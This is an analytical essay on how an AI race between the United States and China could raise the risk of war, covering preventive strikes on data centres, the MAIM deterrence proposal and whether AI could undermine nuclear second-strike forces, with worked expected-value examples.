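A crisis changes how leaders interpret the same evidence. Suppose that in peacetime a government thinks one unusual outbreak in 1,000 is an attack. If it finds a clue that is five times as likely in an attack as in a natural outbreak, its estimate should rise to about 0.5%. In a crisis, the government might start by assuming that one in 20 is an attack, and the same clue would raise its estimate to about 21%. No leader should start a nuclear war over a 21% chance, but some might put their forces on alert, which could convince the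 other side that an attack was coming.

Most of the available clues are weak. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* (2020) explains that a rare pathogen does not prove an attack, because rare pathogens also cause natural outbreaks, and that attackers have used common pathogens. Timing can also mislead. According to *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020), suspicion falls on the warring parties if an incident happens during a conflict, so an innocent country may become the main suspect at the time when a mistake would be most dangerous.

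Better attribution (working out where an outbreak came from and who was responsible) could correct such a mistake. If investigators found evidence that was 50 times as likely in a natural outbreak as in an attack, the government in the example should lower its estimate from 21% to about 0.5%. Reliable attribution would also discourage real attacks, because a state could no longer count on escaping blame.

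No international body now has clear responsibility for investigating suspected biological accidents and attacks. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged biological attack, but only at a member state's request, and by 2023 nobody had used this power for a biological case. The World Health Organization usually responds first to an outbreak, but Yassif and colleagues doubt that it could or would investigate an accident or attack very far. NTI, where all three worked, has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism to fill the gap. A small permanent team in the secretary-general's office would analyse data continuously and could begin an investigation quickly.

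Such a team might still be too slow for a crisis that lasts only days, and it would need samples and records that a frightened or guilty government might withhold. An attacker might also use AI-generated disinformation to hide its role, a possibility raised in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) observe that abilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new groups. Investigators would therefore have more suspects to rule out before they could clear a rival government.

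## Could one state attack another to stop its AI programme?

A government that believed a rival's AI programme would soon leave it defenceless might launch a preventive attack while it still could. It might bomb the data centres where the rival trains and runs its models, or use spies and hackers to sabotage them. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so even a limited attack by one on the other could lead to retaliation that escalates into nuclear war.

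The case for expecting such an attack depends on five claims:

- Advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage.
- A rival would see this coming.
- The leading state could not credibly promise restraint.
- An attack could stop the programme, or delay it for long enough to matter.
- Attacking would look better to the rival than waiting.

If the five claims were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 3%. But they are not independent, because a government convinced that AI will decide who dominates the world will probably find the other claims easier to believe.

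### Would AI bring a decisive advantage?

The main reason to think one state might attack another to stop its AI programme is how fast AI could speed up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" if companies keep scaling it up. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal about two and a half years of progress at the ordinary rate.

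An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, points out that the only country with AGI could have a reason to conquer its rivals before they caught up. A rival that expected this would have a reason to strike first.

However, a state has to turn technology into power before it can dominate anyone. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that this would not happen automatically. AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. An AI system might design a better missile in an afternoon, but the armed forces would still have to test it, build a factory and train crews.

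The lead might also be too short to use. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line, and that competitors could copy AGI as they have copied other technologies. It estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3 months. Spies could shorten the gap further by stealing a model.

The Asia Society notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union in that time, although it had few bombs at first and chose not to use them against Moscow. A three-month lead in AI might not bring dominance either. But unlike a bomb, AI may be able to design its successor, so a short lead could matter more. Published models are also an imperfect guide to the size of a lead, because a company could use its best system privately for months before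 a rival knew it existed.

People who fear a decisive advantage are often vague about what it would be. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how American worries about AI misuse narrowed around 2021 and 2022 to the fear that China would get AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". Even a large lead would not be decisive if the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and experts disagree about whether AI could remove that ability.

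A lasting, decisive lead therefore seems possible but far from certain. Still, the country that is behind might find even a modest chance of being permanently dominated intolerable.

### Would a rival see it coming, and could the leader reassure it?

Governments may not take the danger seriously enough to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This would be bad for safety but would make preventive war less likely.

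Some military writers already take AGI seriously. In January 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published a full-page article, "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (translated in *PLA Daily Translation*, 2026). One newspaper article is not government policy, though. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

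Even a worried government would struggle to tell how close its rival was to building a superintelligence. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the two apart. No instrument can measure an AI system's abilities this way. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and the centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips it holds, but neither shows whether the chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

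Secrecy could prevent an attack by keeping a rival government from noticing the programme, but it could also lead the rival to attack a programme that was nowhere near AGI. Racing makes such a false alarm more likely because it encourages secrecy. Stokes adds that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, so governments might disagree about whether a rival already had it.

If the rival does expect a shift in power, the leader could promise not to abuse its advantage. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon explained why such promises often fail. Once a state has become much stronger, nobody can make it keep promises it made when it was weaker. A declining state may therefore choose to fight early, even though both sides would prefer a peaceful deal if the rising state could be trusted to keep it.

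AI makes the problem worse because the leading state may not know what its system will be able to do, or who will control its government in five years. It could share access to the system or let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, but either step might give away its lead. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might eventually help states make binding commitments. However, a frightened rival might act before AGI exists. Agreed limits on AI could reassure the rival sooner, if each side could check that the other was keeping to them.

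### Could an attack stop a programme?

Bombing a data centre destroys chips but leaves intact what researchers know and any copies of the model stored elsewhere. The effect of an attack therefore depends on how long the state would need, with its surviving chips and people, to catch up with where it would have been without the attack.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes a model for estimating this delay. The model starts with a forecast of each country's computing power and of how that power drives improvements in AI software. It then removes some of one country's computing power and calculates how much later that country reaches various milestones. The results depend on what share of the country's computing the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the factories and suppliers that would replace the chips, whether the strikes continue, and whether the victim gives its remaining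 chips to the leading project.

An attack on a country's computing power may not slow its leading AI project, because the government could redirect whatever survives to that project. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and the project uses 20 of them. An attack destroys 80 units, spread evenly across the country. If the government takes over the remaining 20 and gives them all to the project, it will have as much computing power as before, while everyone else in the country will have none.

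If the attack destroyed 95 units, the project would have five left, a quarter of the 20 it started with. If the country could triple its computing power every year, the project would be back to 20 units in about 15 months. To delay it for longer, the attacker would have to destroy the supply of new chips or keep bombing, which would mean fighting a war. The victim might also decide to pursue AGI more urgently and more secretly.

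Cyberattacks would be easier to deny and might kill nobody. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes suggests cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether they would work. A hacker who corrupts one training run may set a project back by weeks, and its engineers will then improve their security. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because the attacks most likely to cause a long delay are also the most likely to start a war.

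### When would attacking look better than waiting?

Even a government that accepted the other four claims would have to decide whether attacking was worth the risk. Here is an invented example. A government thinks that domination by its rival would cost it 100, in whatever units it uses to measure harm, and that this has a probability of 0.3 if it does nothing. A strike would cut the probability to 0.1. The expected gain is

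(0.3 − 0.1) × 100 = 20.

The strike also has a 10% chance of starting a war, which would mean a loss of 300. The expected loss of 30 is larger than the gain of 20, so the government waits.

Now suppose the government believes the probability of domination is 0.6. If a strike would still cut it to 0.1, the gain rises to 50, which is more than the expected loss from war, so the government attacks. The decision changes once the government believes the probability is above 0.4, even if the rival's chips, models and weapons are the same in both cases.

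The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions. Domination always costs 100, and a strike always cuts its probability to 0.1.

| Believed probability of domination without a strike | Chance that a strike starts a war | Cost of the war | Net gain from striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 300 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 300 | +20 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 300 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 1,000 | −50 |

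The last row is closest to the case of two nuclear powers. If a war would be ten times as bad as being dominated, a 10% chance of war has an expected harm of 100. Even a government certain of being dominated would gain only 90 by striking, so it would not strike. But if the same government thought the chance of war was 5%, the expected harm would fall to 50, and it would strike. In this example, nuclear weapons prevent the attack only if leaders take the danger of escalation seriously.

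Beliefs therefore matter as much as capabilities, and racing affects them. When American politicians describe AI as a contest for global dominance, they encourage Beijing to expect domination if it loses. Much of the risk of a preventive attack comes from this rivalry rather than from AI itself. The same technology would be less frightening if it belonged to a country that its neighbours trusted, or if several countries acquired it at about the same time.

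The example leaves out other options. A state that is behind could try to steal its rival's model. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to do this if China gets AGI first. Suppose that theft would cut the probability of domination from 0.6 to 0.3 and carry a 1% chance of the war, with its loss of 300. The net gain would be 27, compared with 20 for a strike. A government could also wait to learn whether its fears are justified, though it might wait so long that an attack could no longer succeed.

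In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced artificial intelligence*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examine these incentives and consider an attack unlikely. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper when they write that it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". Training an AI model looks like ordinary business, and a president would have to explain to the public why stopping it was worth risking millions of lives.

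The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports this view. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country could answer with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but decided against it. In these cases the attacker, or potential attacker, was much stronger than its target, which is not true of the United States and China today.

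The Cuban missile crisis is the main reason for doubt. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 and might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. However, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes some of his advisers wanted, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba as part of a bargain. The crisis shows that leaders will accept a risk of nuclear war, but may also look hard for a less violent option than an attack.

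### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against racing because the advantage that makes an AI race worth winning also gives the losing state a reason to attack. They also warn that the winner may lose control of its AI, and that concentrating so much power may undermine liberal democracy at home.

The earlier example, seen from the leader's side, shows how the trap works. Suppose domination is worth 100 to the leader, and it has a 0.3 chance of achieving it without racing, for an expected value of 30. Racing would raise the chance to 0.6, and the expected value to 60, if the rival did not attack. But at 0.6 the rival does attack. The leader's chance of domination then falls to 0.1, worth 10, and it also faces a 0.1 chance of a war that it values at −300. Its expected value is now −20, compared with 30 if it had not raced.

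In this example, the leader should race only if it thinks the chance of a strike is below three in eight. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather hold back than race if it trusted the other to hold back too.

Racing would provoke an attack only if both sides believed superintelligence would be decisive. If Washington believes this but Beijing sees AI as a useful technology for factories, Washington can race without provoking an attack. This may be roughly the situation now, given how little AGI features in China's published plans. But relying on Beijing to stay indifferent would be risky, because American officials keep explaining in public how much is at stake.

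### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of attack could make the race safer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. If every state expects its bid to be sabotaged, none has a reason to make one.

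Hendrycks and his co-authors think that MAIM already describes the world, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. As Oscar Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they predict that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were about to develop superintelligence alone. The great powers would then launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even bomb the computers and power supplies it needed for training.

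The name MAIM imitates mutually assured destruction, in which a state retaliates after a nuclear attack that it would almost certainly notice. Under MAIM, however, a state has to attack first, in response to research that it may not be able to see. If the threat fails to deter, the state must either back down or carry out the preventive attack that everyone wanted to avoid.

Detection is therefore a serious problem. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the proposers' own summary for an online forum, recommends making data centres more transparent to rivals. This would help rivals monitor large, known sites, and the biggest training runs may be too large to hide. But a state that wanted to dominate the world would keep its most important work out of the sites it opened.

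The threat also needs a red line, and nobody has agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance. One candidate is AI that improves itself, but Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of this are arguably already visible, because AI agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. If the change comes in many small steps, a rival may never find one that seems worth a war. To address this, the proposal would have states communicate clear escalation ladders, meaning a series of increasingly severe responses. A state could then respond to a small step with a small act of sabotage, though the two sides could still disagree about whether the step had happened.

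A state that expects an attack can also make its chips harder to destroy by spreading them across many sites, putting some underground and keeping others in reserve. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that a saboteur does not have to find every site if it can corrupt the software or cut off the electricity. MAIM would then depend heavily on covert attacks, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how well those would work against a well-defended project.

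The remaining objection is that an attack could escalate, because the victim may hit back. The proposal calls for states to put AI data centres far from cities, so that bombing one would kill fewer people. It also includes covert cyberattacks among the options, which a victim could publicly ignore if it did not want a war. These measures would probably lower the risk from each attack, but they might also make states more willing to attack. If each attack carried a 2% chance of war, ten attacks would together carry about an 18% chance.

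Critics of MAIM, including Peter Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), therefore doubt that it would work. A defender can answer that Hendrycks and his co-authors were partly describing what states would do anyway, and that sabotage is safer with known rules than without them. This is a fair point if states are already willing to sabotage each other's AI, but if they are not, announcing a doctrine of sabotage could make them more willing to try it.

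In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend almost the opposite. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, an idea they took from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country confident that it could survive an attack, or a rival's temporary lead, would have less reason to panic, and an attacker would gain less by striking.

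The two strategies conflict because MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted their missile defences and left each side open to the other's retaliation. But that treaty covered large physical systems that both sides could count, and governments today would have to leave an industry worth trillions of dollars exposed to sabotage. Resilience seems easier for a government to accept, although a rival might see it as preparation for an unstoppable bid for dominance.

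### What Stokes's report recommends

The idea of attacking an AI programme received wide publicity in September 2026, after Stokes published his CNAS report. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reported that Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration, wanted the government to study diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military ways to stop China from getting AGI first. The military options included striking data centres before China developed AGI. American agencies would have to work out which sites to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

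The headline is accurate but gives a misleading impression of the report, whose summary makes nine recommendations and does not mention strikes. The relevant one is to hold an exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project, and another is to create diplomatic channels with China for discussing AI. The summary also warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict. According to the French technology site Developpez.com, Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

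An exercise might show officials why an attack would be a bad idea. RAND has run exercises on related questions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants face an AI crisis and a simulated national security adviser leads them through the American response. Governments also plan for many wars that they hope never to fight, so planning for a strike does not mean that one is likely.

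Still, the publicity may have done some harm. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told reporters that striking data centres because of what China might do with them would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) ran a headline saying an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. Its article called the data centres civilian infrastructure and accused the report of pushing technological competition towards a shooting war. Stokes does not work for the government, and strikes were only one of the options he considered. But a Chinese official who read the article could reasonably conclude that China needed to hide its data centres or build ways to retaliate, which is how a security dilemma begins.

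### Taiwan

The AI race is most likely to contribute to a war where the United States and China already have a reason to fight. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and the United States sells it weapons and has never ruled out defending it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

If chips decide who wins the AI race, whoever controls Taiwan's chip factories has great influence over the result. American leaders would have a stronger reason to defend the island. Chinese leaders might see less to lose from a war that stopped the factories, because American export controls prevent Chinese companies from freely buying the best chips. A blockade or an attack on Taiwan could slow American AI without touching American territory, so it might look less dangerous than bombing a data centre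 in Texas.

China has good reasons to hold back. Losing Taiwan's factories would slow the growth of American AI but not remove its lead, because American companies would still have the chips they already own. The war would also damage China's economy, and Taiwan will gradually become less important as chip companies build factories in other countries. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, and its government would consider many other things when deciding whether to invade. AI might therefore add only a little to the risk of an invasion, but an invasion is one of the most likely causes of a war between nuclear powers.

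Once a war had started, data centres would become much more tempting targets. In the example above, when the government puts the probability of domination at 0.3, only the fear of starting a war stops it from striking. If the two countries are already fighting, much of that deterrent is gone, but the gain of 20 remains. The Star notes that Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. Attacks on data centres in China or the United States would extend a war over Taiwan to the territory of two nuclear powers, and each might wonder whether its nuclear forces were the next target.

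## Could AI make nuclear-armed states doubt that they can retaliate?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike. A state with 50 missiles that nobody can find has a stronger deterrent than one with 1,000 missiles that an enemy could destroy in a morning. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear forces keep it quite safe from invasion even though its economy is minuscule next to those of the United States and China.

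Deterrence also depends on what each side believes. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), mutually assured destruction prevails when each side recognises that both can retaliate. A government could therefore lose confidence in its deterrent long before anyone could destroy it.

To protect its nuclear weapons, the United States spreads them among submarines, underground silos and bombers. Russia and China also move some missiles around on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, how AI might threaten these forces. An attacker could try to destroy every weapon, intercept the missiles that survive, or stop leaders from ordering retaliation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will make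 any of these reliable.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. The table shows how this changes as the attacker improves. The last column covers the case where the launchers' fates are fully linked, so the attack destroys either all of them or none.

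| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives, if fates are independent | Chance that none survives, if all share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% |

The weak assumption is that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. An attacker would use the same satellites, software and intelligence against many launchers, so a method that found one would probably find others, and a decoy that fooled the attacker once would probably fool it again. The truth probably lies between the last two columns. For example, the attacker might have an 80% chance of having good information and destroying each launcher with probability 0.99, and a 20% chance of falling for decoys, which would lower that probability to 0.79 and leave about 21 launchers. Five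 launchers would still survive on average, but the chance that none does would be about 29%, roughly 50 times the figure for independent fates.

Fearon argues that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right. If an attack had 1,000 essential, independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, it would succeed only 37% of the time. This argument is weaker if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. His stronger argument is that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of success, because nobody can rehearse the attack under real conditions.

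*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would have to be to justify a first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage if it fails and I is the upfront cost. If I is negligible, a strike with a 0.6% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 160 times the damage from failure. At 37%, the prize must be worth 1.7 times the damage, and at 90% only about a tenth of it. Deterrence is therefore very strong when the chance of success is low, but weakens quickly as that chance approaches 100%.

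The formula treats every failed strike as equally bad, and strategists disagree about whether it should. Most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. But American governments have long followed a policy of damage limitation, based on the view that losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20. Anyone who accepts that view has a reason to want better AI for finding weapons, even if it never finds them all.

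### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might help find them by combining data from many kinds of sensor and picking out faint signs that people would miss. Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough, because an attacker would have to search an enormous and noisy ocean while its enemy tried to mislead it. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so overlooking a single vessel could be disastrous for the attacker.

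AI looks better suited to finding mobile launchers. Satellites and other sources already produce more data than human analysts can examine, and AI is good at recognising patterns in large datasets. Better tracking would matter more to Russia and China than to the United States, which has no mobile launchers. But Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, point out that even if an attacker knew exactly where a launcher was, the launcher could move after the attacker fired.

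States can also respond cheaply by hiding roads under netting, building decoys and moving launchers at night, none of which requires advanced AI. An analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, suggests that states with advanced AI could also use it to create false satellite images or direct underwater drones that imitate submarines. According to the analysis, any lead in the contest between hiding and finding would probably be brief and hard to judge at the time.

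Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is less reassuring, arguing that AI, combined with other technologies, has already given armed forces a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to car insurers using a phone app to learn how their customers drive. The comparison is not very convincing, because drivers install the app willingly to get a discount, while a submarine's crew tries hard to avoid detection. Bracken also thinks that no technological advantage lasts long.

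The Cold War provides some support for both sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States was never able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once. Nuclear forces can therefore become temporarily vulnerable without AI, and deterrence can survive this.

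Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Such a long forecast is hard to be confident in because AI may speed up research into new sensors. Edward Geist of RAND, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, argues in a later book that some of the calculations needed to find weapons may be too difficult for any computer. If Geist is right, even a superintelligent AI could not find every weapon, but Winter-Levy is not sure he would make that strong a claim himself.

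### Would better missile defence make a first strike possible?

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose again that an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and that each surviving launcher fires one missile. If the attacker's defences stop 80% of those missiles, each launcher has only a 1% chance of surviving the strike and getting its missile through. Assuming each launcher's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that no missile gets through rises from 0.6% to 37%. Against all 100 missiles, the same defences would let about 20 through. Defences that could not stop a full attack could therefore still be valuable to a state that struck first, so a rival may find them threatening.

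Building a shield against nuclear missiles is very hard. Defenders have less than 30 minutes to detect and destroy missiles that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and must distinguish real warheads from decoys. AI could help track the missiles and perhaps design interceptors. But the attacker can add decoys for less than the defender pays for interceptors, and can change its tactics while the defences are being built. In 2025, the United States was discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Winter-Levy thought at the time that it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

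Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, thinks AI could change these economics. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defender would have the advantage. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) applies the same reasoning to the other systems that a disarming strike would require.

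The example depends on costs falling a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts only that they could fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor and the missile equally expensive. Even a tenfold fall may be optimistic. Production accounts for 31% to 51% of spending at the two rocket companies he uses as evidence. If AI eliminated all their other costs but left production unchanged, their total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. AI would probably make production cheaper too, and Pimpale expects bigger savings in defence work because it involves more paperwork and expensive security clearances. His argument is still useful because it identifies a measure to track, the cost of each side's next weapon compared with the cost of defeating it.

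Fearon notes that even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon, because states could find other ways to deliver them. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

### Interference with command systems

A state can't retaliate with the weapons that survive an attack if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors and networks that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, but that this threat is also the hardest to assess because governments keep the systems' weaknesses and defences secret.

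A successful cyberattack on a nuclear command system might only delay retaliation. The American system has more than 150 parts, many of which back each other up. Britain's prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority to lower-ranking officers if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. The attacker would therefore still have to find and destroy the weapons. AI may help defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

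Even a failed attempt could be dangerous. A government that found an intruder in its command network might not know whether the intruder was spying or preparing for war. If it assumed the intruder was preparing for war, it might raise the alert level of its forces or even launch them.

### Could an attacker ever be sure?

Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system was right and had identified every decoy, and then order hundreds or even thousands of nuclear launches based on that belief. The system's success in past exercises would be weak evidence, because China would have had no reason to reveal its best deception methods.

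The best argument that deterrence will hold is that even a much better AI system could leave its owner unsure whether it had missed something. Fearon therefore thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, even if AI improves the odds of success. He is more worried about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

Attackers and defenders need different amounts of certainty. Nearly any attacker would be deterred if it had only a 37% chance of destroying every launcher, since it would face a 63% chance of nuclear retaliation. But the government that owned the launchers would be terrified by a 37% chance of losing them all. AI could therefore make a state much less secure even if a first strike against it remained far too risky to attempt.

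### How fear of vulnerability could lead to war

Geist and Lohn based their paper on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with experts on AI and nuclear weapons. They concluded that a system for tracking missiles "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A nearly effective system might even be more dangerous than one that works, because neither side would know what it could do.

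A government that fears it couldn't retaliate could build more weapons. If it wants 20 missiles to survive an attack and thinks its rival can destroy 95% of its arsenal, it needs 400 missiles. If it comes to believe the rival can destroy 99%, it needs 2,000, even if the rival's capabilities haven't changed. The rival would see 1,600 new missiles and might worry that they were for a first strike.

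The government could also plan to launch its missiles during an attack instead of waiting to see what survived. This would make the country harder to disarm, but it would leave leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. In a crisis, they might feel they had to use their weapons before losing them. Winter-Levy acknowledges that some countermeasures also make accidents more likely. Faster mobile launchers are more likely to crash, and giving more officers the power to launch increases the chance that one will launch wrongly.

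Optimists and pessimists disagree less than they first appear to. Geist thinks AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible, yet he and Lohn warn that fear of such a strike could cause a war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect second-strike capability to survive, but they also expect a costly and frightening arms race.

Uncertainty may also have a calming effect. The Modern War Institute suggests it could discourage first strikes, since an attacker would not know how many weapons it had missed. Geist and Lohn write that a state confident that it can fool its rival's AI might trust its own forces again. Both effects would help most in peacetime, when a worried government has time to wait and check.

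### Are governments already reacting to AI?

Few of the recent weapons decisions that analysts discuss in this debate are clearly responses to AI. Russia revealed an early version of Poseidon, a self-guiding torpedo, on television in 2015. Progress in AI helped make the weapon possible, but Fearon links it to Russian concern about American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

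Geist and Lohn partly blame AI for Russia's return to large missiles in fixed silos. Russia had planned to rely on mobile missiles, but its leaders began to worry that the United States would learn to find them. That fear has a long history, though, and in the late 1980s a US research project tried to use the AI of the time to target Soviet mobile launchers.

The United States is developing Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme that revives the idea of interceptors in space. Pimpale says a 1980s version failed because of its cost. He thinks AI could make such a system affordable, but does not claim that AI is why the United States started Golden Dome. The Modern War Institute asks whether fear of Golden Dome could push rivals towards automated retaliation. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangered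 its command system, but it did not mention AI.

The public evidence does not show that AI is driving a nuclear arms race. Older fears about missile defence and first strikes explain governments' nuclear decisions well enough, though AI could make those fears worse. Governments also keep much of their nuclear planning secret, so AI may already matter more than they admit.

### Goldstein and Salib's argument

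*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that whether nuclear deterrence survives AGI matters more than who wins the race to build it. The winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, because it still cannot safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. But if AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger, whoever wins. States that fear losing their deterrent may give more people the power to launch nuclear weapons, or build "dead hand" systems that launch them automatically. Both steps would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

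Even if deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race would gain a great deal. States rarely threaten nuclear war over conflicts that do not endanger their survival, so a country with AGI could win more proxy wars and wars in disputed regions. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. Many American officials would consider that a serious defeat, so they may keep racing even if they believe deterrence would survive.

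The argument also covers only briefly the possibility that AGI would weaken deterrence without destroying it. The state leading the race might then be able to threaten its rivals more effectively without feeling safe enough to attack. This would give states reason both to race and to fear the race.

Goldstein and Salib want military and AI experts to study the problem together soon, because AGI may be only a few years away. This is a modest remedy, since a study would not restrain anyone and outsiders could not see the secret information that matters most. But a study could correct exaggerated claims about what AI can do to nuclear forces, which would be valuable if false beliefs could start a war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also want the two groups to talk more, and they want governments to check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit.

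### What racing adds

Racing gives states less time to protect their forces. Suppose a state needs five years to build quieter submarines and better decoys. If its rival's AI takes six years to become a serious threat, the state is ready in time. If racing shortens that to two years, the state is vulnerable for three years.

The experts at RAND's workshops agreed that the most dangerous time would come just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. Racing could bring several such periods close together, with each new system arriving before either side had learned the limits of the last one. Armed forces are often slow to adopt new technology, which may prevent sudden changes but would also delay the defender's countermeasures.

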